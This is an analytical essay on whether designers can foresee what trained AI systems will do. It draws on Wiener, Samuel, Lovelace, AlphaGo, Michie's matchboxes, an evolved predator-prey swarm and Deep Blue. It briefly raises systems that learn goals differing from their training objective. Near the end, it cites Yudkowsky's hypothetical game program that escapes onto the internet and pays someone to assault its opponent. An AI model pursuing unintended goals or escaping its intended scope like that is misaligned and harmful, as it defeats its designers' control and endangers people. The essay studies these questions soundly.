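# Can designers know in advance what a trained AI system will do? The cases of game-playing and content-generating programs

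## What a designer can know about a trained system before it runs

A trained AI system is a computer program that relies on numbers set by an automatic procedure rather than by hand. The procedure runs the system on examples, or through many rounds of a game, and adjusts the numbers wherever the system scores badly. These programs play poker and Go, generate music and pictures, steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. Their designers decide a great deal about them and usually have firm expectations, such as that a chess program will play chess. Doubts about such expectations go back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener remarked that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies fast enough to baffle their programmers. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses his remark as an epigraph.

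Whether Wiener was right depends largely on what we ask programmers to predict. A programmer can be sure that a program will play chess and fairly sure that it will win, but still be unable to predict its next move.

### From written instructions to trained numbers

In ordinary programming, a person decides what the computer should do and writes the instructions for it. *AI Is Not Software*, an online essay for general readers, describes how programmers check their work with "unit tests", small cases with known right answers. If the program fails one, somebody finds the faulty instruction and corrects it. A trained system has no such instruction to correct. Developers choose a structure and a body of data, and an algorithm uses these to produce a huge set of numbers that no person picked. Some readers objected to the essay's title because software still has to run the numbers. One suggested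 the weaker claim that certain intuitions about software fail for some of the things software does. That claim seems right, and only that claim matters for prediction.

The simplest case of training is fitting a straight line to points on a graph. The line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height. The designer picks a measure of error, such as the average squared distance between the line and the points, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts both numbers in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The training objective is the score that training adjusts a system to raise, which here is the negative of the error. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, an essay that treats modern AI as a form of curve-fitting, argues that an objective implies nothing apart from the data ("Mean squared error of what?").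 The same objective yields a different line if the points are different.

Most current systems are neural networks, which do the same thing at a very different scale. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Designers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of nodes and connections, and training sets the weights. For example, a network learning to label photographs gives a probability for each possible label, and its score depends on the probability it gave the correct one. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise that probability, and repeats the process an enormous number of times.

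Nobody can work out everything a large network will do by reading its billions of weights, the way anyone can calculate every point on a straight line from its slope and intercept. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the inner workings of such models as still poorly understood. Developers train large models in several stages, each with its own objective, starting with pre-training on vast collections of text, images or sound. In later rounds, developers reward desirable outputs and penalize undesirable ones. They test the model between these rounds and typically continue until the results meet their specifications, so they learn what the model does partly by running it.

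How much designers might fail to foresee depends on the kind of system. Developers train a narrow system for a single task or a small set of tasks, and its outputs are confined to those tasks. A chess program, for example, can produce only chess moves. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, including some that nobody explicitly trained it to do. The distinction is not always clear. The *International AI Safety Report* counts image generators as general-purpose, along with models that predict the structures of many classes of molecule, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks.

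### Output, behaviour, outcome and scope

Four different things can be the object of a prediction about a trained system:

- An output is one particular thing the system produces: a move, a bet, a note, a sentence.
- Behaviour is the kind of thing it does across many outputs, such as bluffing at poker or composing in a given style.
- An outcome is where a run of outputs ends up, for instance a won game.
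- Scope is the range of activities the system can and does engage in.

Someone can succeed at one of these and fail at another. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each complete 62.5 per cent of their journeys. One system succeeds less often as roads become more winding and another as fog gets thicker, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can forecast whether a trip with either will go well. Two of the others succeed and fail in no simple pattern. Someone who knows only the average cannot tell the six apart. The passenger does not need to predict individual turns of the wheel in any of these cases.

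*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a long essay against building AI that is at once autonomous, general and superhuman, uses a similar three-part scheme. Its second chapter, *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks*, separates a system's scope (the domains over which it applies), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results ("its actual outputs"). These results are easy to mistake for outcomes, but they are outputs in the sense of the list above. The scheme has no separate category for outcomes, and this omission matters because an outcome can be predictable when the outputs leading to it are not. In the standard example, almost anybody can predict that a strong chess program will win, though nobody can predict its moves.

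Aguirre claims that conventional software and narrow AI have predictable scope and behaviour but may have unpredictable results, while in general-purpose AI all three may be unpredictable. He adds that this is "really just another way to define narrow AI", so the claim about narrow systems is less informative than it looks. If a system counts as narrow only when its behaviour is predictable, then by definition no narrow system's behaviour could surprise its designers. Defining narrow systems by their task and possible outputs avoids this problem. That definition more or less fixes their scope from the start, but leaves open whether the designers of a poker program know in advance that it will bluff.

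Designers can inspect every number in a trained system, but its outputs can still be hard to predict. In a note to the same chapter, Aguirre gives three reasons. First, sometimes nobody can tell what an algorithm will do without running it. This is especially clear in chess and Go, where a person who could predict the program's moves could also beat it. Second, outputs may contain randomness, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Third, unexpected abilities can arise in training, which makes even the types of things a system will do uncertain. Only this third reason concerns scope, and Aguirre thinks it matters most for safety.

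Theorems support the first reason, as Aguirre says, but they prove less than people sometimes think. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, according to which no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has some non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't prevent designers from settling the question for one particular program, and they often do.

He also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which comes closer to the designers' difficulty. Wolfram studied cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines an automaton as irreducible if the only way to know its state after *n* steps is to run it for *n* steps. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) calls this definition too fragile. A system should still count as irreducible if the only other way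 to reach step *n* goes through steps very like the system's own, but "very like" is hard to define.

A system whose details are computationally irreducible can still be predictable at a coarser level. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped neighbouring cells of the 256 simplest one-dimensional automata into blocks and looked for rules that would track the blocks without tracking the details inside them. They found such rules for 240 of the automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but when cells are grouped in threes and a block is marked only if all three are on, the marks follow a much simpler rule and settle into a steady state. This is good evidence that predictability depends on the level of description, though only for automata, and a predictable description may reveal little.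 The one they found for rule 110, the only automaton in the set that they knew had been proven irreducible, goes blank after one step.

### Foreseeing, reproducing and explaining

A designer who runs a copy of a system learns in advance, in a sense, what the original will do. If the original later gets the same input, and any random draws fall the same way, it will produce the same output. Most testing works by reproducing outputs in this way. Foreseeing an output means working it out from knowledge of the design, the data and the objective, without carrying out the computation. The difference matters in practice because a copy gives answers only for the inputs that somebody thought to try. The amendment in *Explaining Emergence* also applies here, because working through a slightly altered version of the computation is hardly more like foresight than running the original.

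Explaining an output afterwards is also different from predicting it. A commentator may give excellent reasons for a chess move that he would never have found. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, where what matters is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. Yampolskiy likewise treats unpredictability as related to unexplainability but distinct from it. Designers can also have outputs checked before they reach anyone, for example by a content filter. They may then be able to stop a bad output that they could not have foreseen.

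How predictable a system is depends on the forecaster's resources. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability as the average error of the best forecasting method that fits within a given budget of data, memory and computing power. A larger budget can lower that error but cannot always bring it to zero. If a biased coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best possible forecast is a 70 per cent chance of heads, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, whatever the budget. So Aguirre's first source of unpredictability may shrink with effort, but randomness in the output sets a lower limit on the error.

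### A learner made of matchboxes

Noughts and crosses is small enough for a person to check all of this by hand, and the game is known to end in a draw if both sides play perfectly. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a machine built from matchboxes and coloured beads that learns to play it. The machine has one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions the opening player can face, and each colour of bead stands for an empty square. To get the machine's move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, tilts it, and looks at which bead rolls to the front.

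The operator trains the system by adding beads of the chosen colour to every box used in the game, three after a win and one after a draw, or by removing the chosen bead from each box after a defeat. The first box offers a corner, an edge or the centre (the other squares are rotations of these) and starts with four beads of each colour, so each opening has a probability of one third. If the first game opens in the corner, the chance of a corner opening in the next game is 7 in 15 after a win, 5 in 13 after a draw and 3 in 11 after a defeat.

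Michie knew everything this machine could do, because its boxes hold beads only for empty squares and it can only place a mark in one. He knew less about how well it would learn to play. Two perfect players always draw, but training need not produce a perfect player. When he simulated a similar learner on a computer against an opponent that moved at random, neither of two duplicate runs reached infallible play. He blamed rewards and penalties that were too strong, so that the program "jumped to premature conclusions". When both sides learned, play was close to expert after a few hundred games.

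Corner, edge and centre openings all lead to a draw against perfect replies, so an objective that counts only results gives them equal credit. Suppose, for simplicity, that both sides play perfectly after the first move. Every game is then a draw and adds one bead of the colour for the opening played, so openings that come up early become more likely to come up again. In this process, which mathematicians call a Pólya urn, the share of corner openings settles down in the long run, but the value it settles at is random. Its mean is one third and its standard deviation is about 13 percentage points. Of two machines built and trained in the same way, one might end up opening in the corner a fifth of the time and the other nearly half.

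Against weaker opponents, results would begin to favour some openings over others, because a corner opening leaves the second player one safe reply out of eight, while an edge or centre opening leaves four. Which openings do better depends on the mistakes the opponent tends to make, and the objective contains no information about those.

Anyone can count the beads in the matchboxes, state the exact odds of the next move, and explain afterwards how those odds came about. A computer version that reused the same random numbers would reproduce a whole game. Michie still cannot foresee which bead will roll forward, and the obscurity of large networks cannot be the reason, because nothing in the matchboxes is hidden.

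Writers draw three lessons from cases like this. Some hold that a system does only what its training fitted it to do, so designers who know the objective and the data can predict its behavior. Others hold that designers know the aim, and often know that the system will achieve it, but do not know what steps it will take, just as the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make. Still others hold that training does not settle even the aim, because a system may learn to pursue a goal other than its training objective, and the difference may not show until the system meets a situation unlike those in training.

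## The view that a trained system does only what it was trained to do

The belief that machines do only what people arrange for them to do is older than any working computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could process. But in Note G, the last of her notes, she cautioned that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Someone who gave the engine the rules of harmony would know in advance that its music would obey them, but might not know what the tune would be.

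People often add the word "only" to Lovelace's second remark. Robert Marks, an electrical and computer engineer at Baylor University, defends her position in his 2022 book *Non-Computable You*. In an excerpt that compares AI to a pencil, he quotes the remark as "It can do [only] whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing had already pointed out, in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), that Lovelace did not write "only". She wrote that the engine can carry out any order we know how to give, and adding "only" turns this into a claim that it can do nothing else. The difference matters for trained systems because designers usually turn to training when they don't know how to write the instructions themselves.

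### Wiener and Samuel on checkers

The best-known dispute over this view took place in the journal *Science* in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He objected above all to the comforting inference that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, so that someone could step in and change its course at any time.

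His main example was checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility (freedom of movement), adds them up for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews the record of earlier games to find which weights go best with winning. Suppose one move captures a piece but loses three points of mobility, while another captures nothing and gains two points. If a piece has a weight of 6 and a point of mobility a weight of 1, the capture scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the other move scores 2, so the program captures. If training lowers the weight of a piece to 4, the capture scores only 1 and the program plays the other move. The programmer chose the factors and the method for adjusting the weights, but the program calculated the new weight from the record of games.

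Wiener reported that checkers programs of this kind could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them. He granted that their list of factors was rigid, but people who had played them found originality in their tactics and even in the weights they learned to give those factors. The programs were clumsy in the endgame because they used one strategy throughout, and it worked badly on a nearly empty board. This weakness counts against his conclusion, since anyone who knew the design could have predicted it without watching a game.

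Wiener also conceded that people may eventually be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would do so too late. If a machine works faster than its makers can follow, it may finish the job before they understand what it is doing. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

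Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had written a checkers program that learned, replied that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his argument. Samuel held that a machine is not a genie. It does not work by magic, it has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, it produces only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer also specified. In his view, the machine can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. He concluded that anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

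Samuel's argument depends on the phrase "subsidiary intentions". In the checkers example, winning is the programmer's intention, and giving up a capture to keep mobility is a subsidiary one that nobody wrote down. Samuel is right that it came from the programmer's rules and the games, not from magic. But we can know some facts without knowing what follows from them, just as we can know two large numbers without knowing their product. Samuel's argument is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's is about when its makers find out what that behaviour will be, so both can be right. In the bottle factory example, the machine did only what followed from the instruction to maximise production, yet the owner did not foresee the bankruptcy.

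Whether the human will is magical or mechanical does not settle whether a program's behavior can be predicted. Wolfram's irreducible cellular automata are wholly mechanical, yet nobody can find their later states without computing the steps in between. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) accepts Samuel's premise that if a computer ever thinks, learns and creates, it will do so by virtue of its program, but rejects the conclusion that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do.

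Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writing as showing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines merely embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and thought it still valid. This view may well be right to blame people for bad results, but people can be to blame for results they failed to foresee.

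### The Lovelace test and move 37

In the early 2000s Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, worked with Paul Bello and David Ferrucci to turn Lovelace's remark into a test. They offered it as a better measure than the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. As Marks, in *Machines with Minds?*, sets out their definition, an artificial agent *A*, designed by a person *H*, passes the Lovelace test if and only if:

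1. *A* outputs *o*;
2. *A* produced *o* through processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
3. *H*, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *A* produced *o*.

A machine fails the test if its designer can explain its output afterwards, even if the designer did not foresee it. Marks's report that no AI has passed is therefore about what designers can explain, and is only weak evidence of what they can predict.

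His main case is AlphaGo, a program made by the Google-owned company DeepMind. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. On the 37th move of one game, AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals seldom do. Lee was so stunned that he left the room. He came back and played well, but lost.

Marks accepts that AlphaGo's programmers did not anticipate the move, but he argues that this doesn't matter because they trained the program to play Go and it played Go. He says the same of computer searches in general. When a program searches a billion designs for the best one, he argues, the result may surprise everybody, but the program has done what its programmers wrote it to do. In the pencil excerpt, Marks credits the creativity to the programmer who chose the set of solutions to search.

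The software developer Brendan Dixon tries to explain move 37 in *Why AI Appears To Create Things*, his Mind Matters article on the match. He writes that DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games between human masters, which gave its play a human slant. DeepMind then had it play over a million games against earlier versions of itself, which took it into positions that people had rarely explored. Dixon attributes both move 37 and a disastrous move that lost AlphaGo the fourth game to this second stage of training. Because his explanation fits a brilliant move and a blunder equally well, nobody could use it to predict which would occur. Dixon would probably not object, since he writes that we have known for decades that we cannot predict the results of any moderately complex program.

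Whether AlphaGo passes the Lovelace test depends on what counts as an explanation, which the test's definition does not specify. AlphaGo's designers could in principle list every calculation that led to move 37. If such a list counts, no working program could pass, because every output has one. If an explanation has to tell a person why the move was better than the alternatives, a system with billions of weights might pass quite often.

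### The swarm that sacrificed its members

Marks's other example comes from his own work and is harder to reconcile with the view that designers can foresee behaviour. The US Office of Naval Research hired Marks and Ben Thompson, of Penn State's Applied Research Lab, to evolve swarms. One can easily find out what a swarm will do under given rules by running a simulation. It is harder to find rules that make the swarm do a given task, so Marks and Thompson used an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of rules and keeps those that score best.

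In one experiment, predators called bullies chased and killed prey called dweebs inside a closed square room. The training objective was how long the swarm survived, measured until the last dweeb died. After training, a single dweeb would lead all the bullies around the room in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies caught it, the survivors scattered and another dweeb took over the role.

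Marks calls this "a complete surprise" and says that nothing in the code explicitly called for sacrifice. But he insists that the program did exactly what its programmers wrote it to do, because they had told it to search for strategies that kept the swarm alive longest. He also warns against reading fear into the huddled dweebs' trembling, which came from rapid adjustments to stay as far as possible from the nearest bully.

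The result is easy to explain in hindsight, but the two competent engineers who wrote the objective did not foresee it. The score depends only on when the last dweeb dies, so the swarm scores higher if the dweebs die one at a time. Suppose there are ten of them and each can survive a chase of 20 seconds. The swarm lasts 20 seconds if the bullies chase them all at once, but 200 if they chase them one after another. The objective gives no weight to the survival of any particular dweeb, so there is no penalty for sacrificing one to protect the rest.

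Marks and Thompson failed to foresee a behaviour that recurred throughout the run, whereas AlphaGo's programmers failed to foresee an output. Marks can still claim to have known the scope of the dweebs' possible actions in advance. He says the dweebs would never turn on a lone bully and kill it, because the code contained no such action. For the same reason, AlphaGo would never taunt Lee or psychoanalyse him to gain an edge.

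These predictions are safe because the systems' possible actions are limited, which has little to do with training. Marks and Thompson decided which actions the dweebs could take before the search began, so a dweeb with random rules could not have killed a bully either. AlphaGo could not taunt anyone even before it had played a game, because it can only output moves on a Go board. Michie's matchboxes are limited in the same way. Predictions of this kind are less useful when the limit is looser, and limiting a system to text excludes very little, because taunts, legal advice and the rules of Go are all text.

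### Knowing the function without knowing the system

Bringsjord has a different defence, which does not depend on limiting the outputs. In a 2020 conversation with Marks, published as Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, he raised an objection he expected from AI developers. He had criticised neural networks as black boxes, but if the developers of a black box do not know how it produces its outputs, it seems to meet the Lovelace test's requirement that its designer cannot explain them.

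Bringsjord answered that we know the function these systems learn, meaning the rule that assigns a correct output to each input, even if we do not know how they came to approximate it. To keep a car in its lane, the system has to turn camera images into a steering angle, and Bringsjord considers that function extremely simple. He says something similar about Go. Perfect play has an exact definition, and people could work it out if they had enough time and energy. He adds that a fast enough machine running a simple algorithm would be invincible and would make one mysterious move after another. Its individual moves would be as hard to foresee as those covered by Vinge's principle, which comes up later in this debate.

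This is a good answer for lane-keeping. An engineer who knows the function can say roughly what the steering should do on a given bend and can recognise a wrong output at once. Go is different, because a person can understand the definition of perfect play completely and still not know the best move in a particular position. In principle, one could work backwards from every finished game, marking each position as won or lost. That is practical for noughts and crosses but not for Go, whose search space Delacroix, a scholar of law and ethics, puts at something like 10¹⁷⁰.

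Moreover, a trained system only approximates the function, and designers cannot learn from the function where the approximation goes wrong. Someone with a complete table of perfect Go moves could not have used it to predict AlphaGo's blunder in the fourth game, because the table would not include that move. To foresee such mistakes, designers need to know about the system itself, and Bringsjord concedes that they lack this knowledge.

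Bringsjord's answer also covers only tasks whose function somebody knows, as he acknowledges when he turns to fiction. While listening to Flannery O'Connor's novel *The Violent Bear It Away*, he was struck by how she could make a reader feel what a character feels in two or three sentences. Nobody has an algorithm for that, he says, so nobody can claim that an algorithm could produce such sentences even in theory. He would take notice if a machine wrote a novel of the right sort, once he had checked that nobody had stored the passages in the machine beforehand. Developers of a system that writes fiction cannot rely on his answer, because they do not know the function.

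### Why strong optimisation might narrow a system

So far the case for predictable scope has rested on limits that designers set by hand, but K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that training can narrow scope too. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that the more strongly people optimise a system for a bounded task, the narrower its abilities will become, whereas many writers on AI risk assume that stronger optimisation broadens them. A car perfected for racing can't carry a load of passengers, and he claims that an efficient translation system will likewise never plan a route for a vehicle.

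Training can remove abilities that a task doesn't need because those abilities use computing. Suppose that designers score a system by *V* − *λC*, where *V* measures how well it does its task, *C* is the computing it uses, and *λ* is the weight they give to computing. An ability that adds *v* to performance and uses *c* of computing raises the score only if *v* is greater than *λc*. An ability with no bearing on the task has a *v* of zero, so full optimisation removes it if *λ* is positive. If *λ* is zero, removing the ability doesn't improve the score, so the ability may or may not remain.

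Drexler limits his claim to objectives that are bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalize both resource use and effects outside the task. He considers these natural conditions for AI systems that provide services. Wiener's bottle factory does not meet them, because its objective had no end date and no penalty for unsold stock. But a designer can penalize only the side effects that the scoring method can detect, so predicting a system's behavior from its objective requires the designer to anticipate some side effects first.

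Drexler also makes an argument about information that does not depend on cost. He argues that information absent from everything a system receives, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. Nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Drexler accepts that neural networks are opaque and may stay so, and that the limits of their competence are fuzzy. But he thinks designers can know, without understanding a system's inner workings, that it will lack abilities far from its task, such as the ability to prove theorems in the case of a vision system.

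This is probably the best reason to expect a narrow system to stay narrow. It rests on engineering analogies and on reasoning about the resources that extra abilities use, which are plausible enough for a translator or a lane-keeper. It is much less useful for predicting how a system will behave within its task. The swarm search was strong optimisation for a bounded task, and sacrifice survived because it raised the score. The argument is also of little use for systems with broad objectives. A system that predicts text will encounter passages containing arithmetic, so an ability to add improves its predictions and may well justify the resources it uses. Drexler himself notes that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation. A broader task makes more abilities relevant, so the argument rules out fewer of them.

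### Surprise and origination

Turing had answered Lovelace on different grounds. He took her to be suggesting that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. Although a critic could object that these surprises show only his carelessness, Turing thought the belief that machines cannot surprise us rests on a more general mistake, which is to assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

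Turing used a small program on the Manchester computer to illustrate how little one can learn about a program by watching it. The program used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried. Turing himself could always get the answer by following the program's steps. The designers of a large neural network are between Turing and an observer who sees only the replies, because they have the program but could not follow its steps by hand in any useful time.

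Turing's remarks on learning machines bear more directly on the dispute. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also asked how a machine's rules can change if they completely describe what it will do. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, while the rules the machine learns hold only for the time being, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Samuel's subsidiary intentions fit this scheme well, so he and Turing could agree on how a learning program works and still disagree about how much its maker knows.

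Turing argued that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A program that learns only whether it won or lost therefore gets at most one yes-or-no answer from each game. When AlphaGo played against itself, the rules of Go determined the winner, so no person supplied those answers. In Samuel's sense, everything in AlphaGo's play came from what people put in, namely the rules, the human games and the learning method. That can be true even if nobody knew of move 37 beforehand.

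Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, argues that Turing answered a claim Lovelace never made, since her notes do not mention surprise. A rainbow may surprise someone although it originates nothing, and a friend may come up with an original theorem without surprising anyone. But Turing had linked surprise with originality. In a 1951 radio broadcast, he said that if a program did something interesting that we had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

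Instead, Delacroix draws two distinctions. The first separates trivial surprises, which merely expose a gap in our calculations, as Turing's did, from those that make us reconsider how we understand something. The second separates surprises that come partly from another person's effort to be original from those that depend entirely on how the surprised person interprets what happened. Move 37 made experts rethink their strategic assumptions, so the surprise was not trivial. But the move was one of many that the rules allowed, and in her view the originality came from the experts when they saw what it meant for the game. To originate something, one must understand the expectations that other people share and challenge them in a way those people can still follow. She thinks current learning machines lack the interpretive abilities to do this.

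Delacroix may well be right about what Lovelace meant. If so, Lovelace's remark doesn't support the view that designers can predict what trained systems will do. On Delacroix's reading, a machine may originate nothing and still do things that no expert anticipated, and she gives move 37 as an example. Turing's reply doesn't address originality, but it is still a good answer to the claim about prediction.

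### What would count against the view

Marks says he would change his mind if a machine passed the Lovelace test by doing something outside what its programmers had written it to do. His examples are AlphaGo beating all comers at the board game Parcheesi, and dweebs attacking bullies without any code for attacking. In the 2020 conversation, he had suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers without additional programming.

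Marks treats a change of task as decisive evidence, but Bringsjord, the test's co-author, was not so sure. As Mind Matters reports, he said it would be creativity, but only of the problem-solving kind. Go and checkers have the same formal structure, and earlier work on programs that play many games suggests the step between them is not very large. He would be more impressed by a machine that took an object people had built for one purpose and used it for something completely different, though even that would fall short of what Lovelace meant by origination.

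Marks's condition is the more useful of the two for a question about prediction, because it concerns scope and anyone can check it. But his examples make it look harder to meet than it is. The dweebs and AlphaGo could not have met it whatever they learned, because their designers gave them no outputs for attacking a bully or moving a checker. A fair test needs a system whose possible outputs extend well beyond the task its designers had in mind.

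It also needs a description of the task written beforehand. Otherwise a defender can always redescribe the task to include whatever the system turns out to do. Suppose developers train a system to predict the next word of a text, and it turns out to play passable chess when someone types in the moves. If its task was to continue ordinary prose, it has done something its developers did not train it to do, and general-purpose models are obvious candidates for meeting Marks's condition. If its task was to produce text of any kind, that includes chess moves, and nothing it could write would count against him.

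## The view that designers know the aim but not the moves

Marks accepted that nobody at DeepMind anticipated move 37, but he thought it didn't matter because AlphaGo was still playing Go. Other writers think we need to explain how the programmers could have good reason to believe that the program would play to win when they could not predict its next move. They usually start with Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a character much cleverer than himself would do.

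*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, applies this thought to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move without a machine's help.

Deep Blue's designers still had some foresight, because they knew how it chose its moves and that it would steer towards positions it could win. Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* is named after this state of mind. The more confident we are of a program's strength, the less sure we are of its next move and the more sure we are of the result.

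How sure we can be of the result also depends on the opponent. Deep Blue lost its 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2, according to a reader's comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue*. It won the 1997 rematch by only 3.5–2.5, according to the University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers knew in both years that it would try to win, but not whether it would succeed. Yampolskiy writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did", but this omits the 1996 loss.

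*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an everyday example. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You cannot predict whether he will turn left or right at any junction, but you can predict that you will arrive at the airport. You would predict the same if he lived in another part of town, because you don't need to know where the drive starts or which turns he will take. Astronomers, by contrast, predict where a planet will be by calculating forward from where it is now. The prediction about the drive works largely because the driver can correct his course. If he finds a road closed, he takes another, much as a chess program chooses afresh after each of its opponent's replies.

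### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Being unable to predict a program's next move is different from treating the program as random. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are therefore the same whether you are playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue.

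Suppose you know nothing about chess strategy and there are 20 legal moves, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. These probabilities are well calibrated, since on average one move in 20 will be the one Deep Blue plays. But a program that chose its moves using these probabilities, call it RandomBlue, would play legal moves at random. You would have a good chance of beating it, though you would still expect to lose to Deep Blue.

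The games end differently because Deep Blue's choice depends on how good a move is, while RandomBlue's depends only on how good you think it is. Suppose you give an odd-looking sacrifice a 10 per cent chance of being strong. You think Deep Blue would play it 50 per cent of the time if it is strong and 1 per cent of the time if it is weak. Your probability that Deep Blue will play it is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9 per cent, so RandomBlue plays it 5.9 per cent of the time whether or not it is strong.

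If Deep Blue makes the sacrifice, the probability that the move is strong rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.059, or about 85 per cent. If RandomBlue makes it, the probability stays at 10 per cent, because a random draw from your own list gives you no new information about the position. So the same surprising move should make you more pessimistic about your game if Deep Blue plays it and more optimistic if RandomBlue does.

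Small differences of this kind add up over a game. If each of 40 turns offered such a sacrifice, RandomBlue would have about an 89 per cent chance of playing at least one weak sacrifice, and Deep Blue about a 30 per cent chance. Your probabilities for single moves are the same for both players, so you could not see this difference from them.

Arbital explains that this is possible only because people cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. If Deep Blue's program leaves nothing to chance, someone who knew the program and had unlimited computing power could calculate its move and give that move a probability of 100 per cent. A RandomBlue that used this person's probabilities would play exactly like Deep Blue.

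The real Deep Blue once made a surprising move because of a bug. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) recounts the episode from a book by Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the computer's programmers. Outside analysts could not agree whether a mysterious move in the 1997 match was weak or subtly strategic. The programmers later found that a bug had made the computer play a different move from the one it had calculated to be best. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum contributor, BB+, quotes the book's account of such a bug, which made Deep Blue move a rook to a square where it lost at once. Deep Blue Jr, a related program, had already lost a pawn because of the same bug in a training match.

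So a surprising move is good evidence of strength only if the program is working properly. If a faulty program would play the weak version of the sacrifice 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, seeing the sacrifice would raise the probability that it is strong to only 36 per cent.

### Where people can still foresee what a stronger player will do

Vinge's principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. A person can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a flawless machine can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. But a machine with no advantage in skill can still be unpredictable because of chance. Michie's matchbox machine, for example, chooses by chance among openings that are equally good against perfect play.

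The same program can also be unpredictable in one setting and predictable in another. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls a system uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. A powerful chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

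This prediction is about scope and, like Marks's remark that AlphaGo would never taunt Lee, relies on the program's limited outputs. Yudkowsky cautions that every computer that plays a game is also a physical object in a complicated world. He imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its computer's transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but it illustrates why designers have to consider what the machine is connected to as well as the rules of the game.

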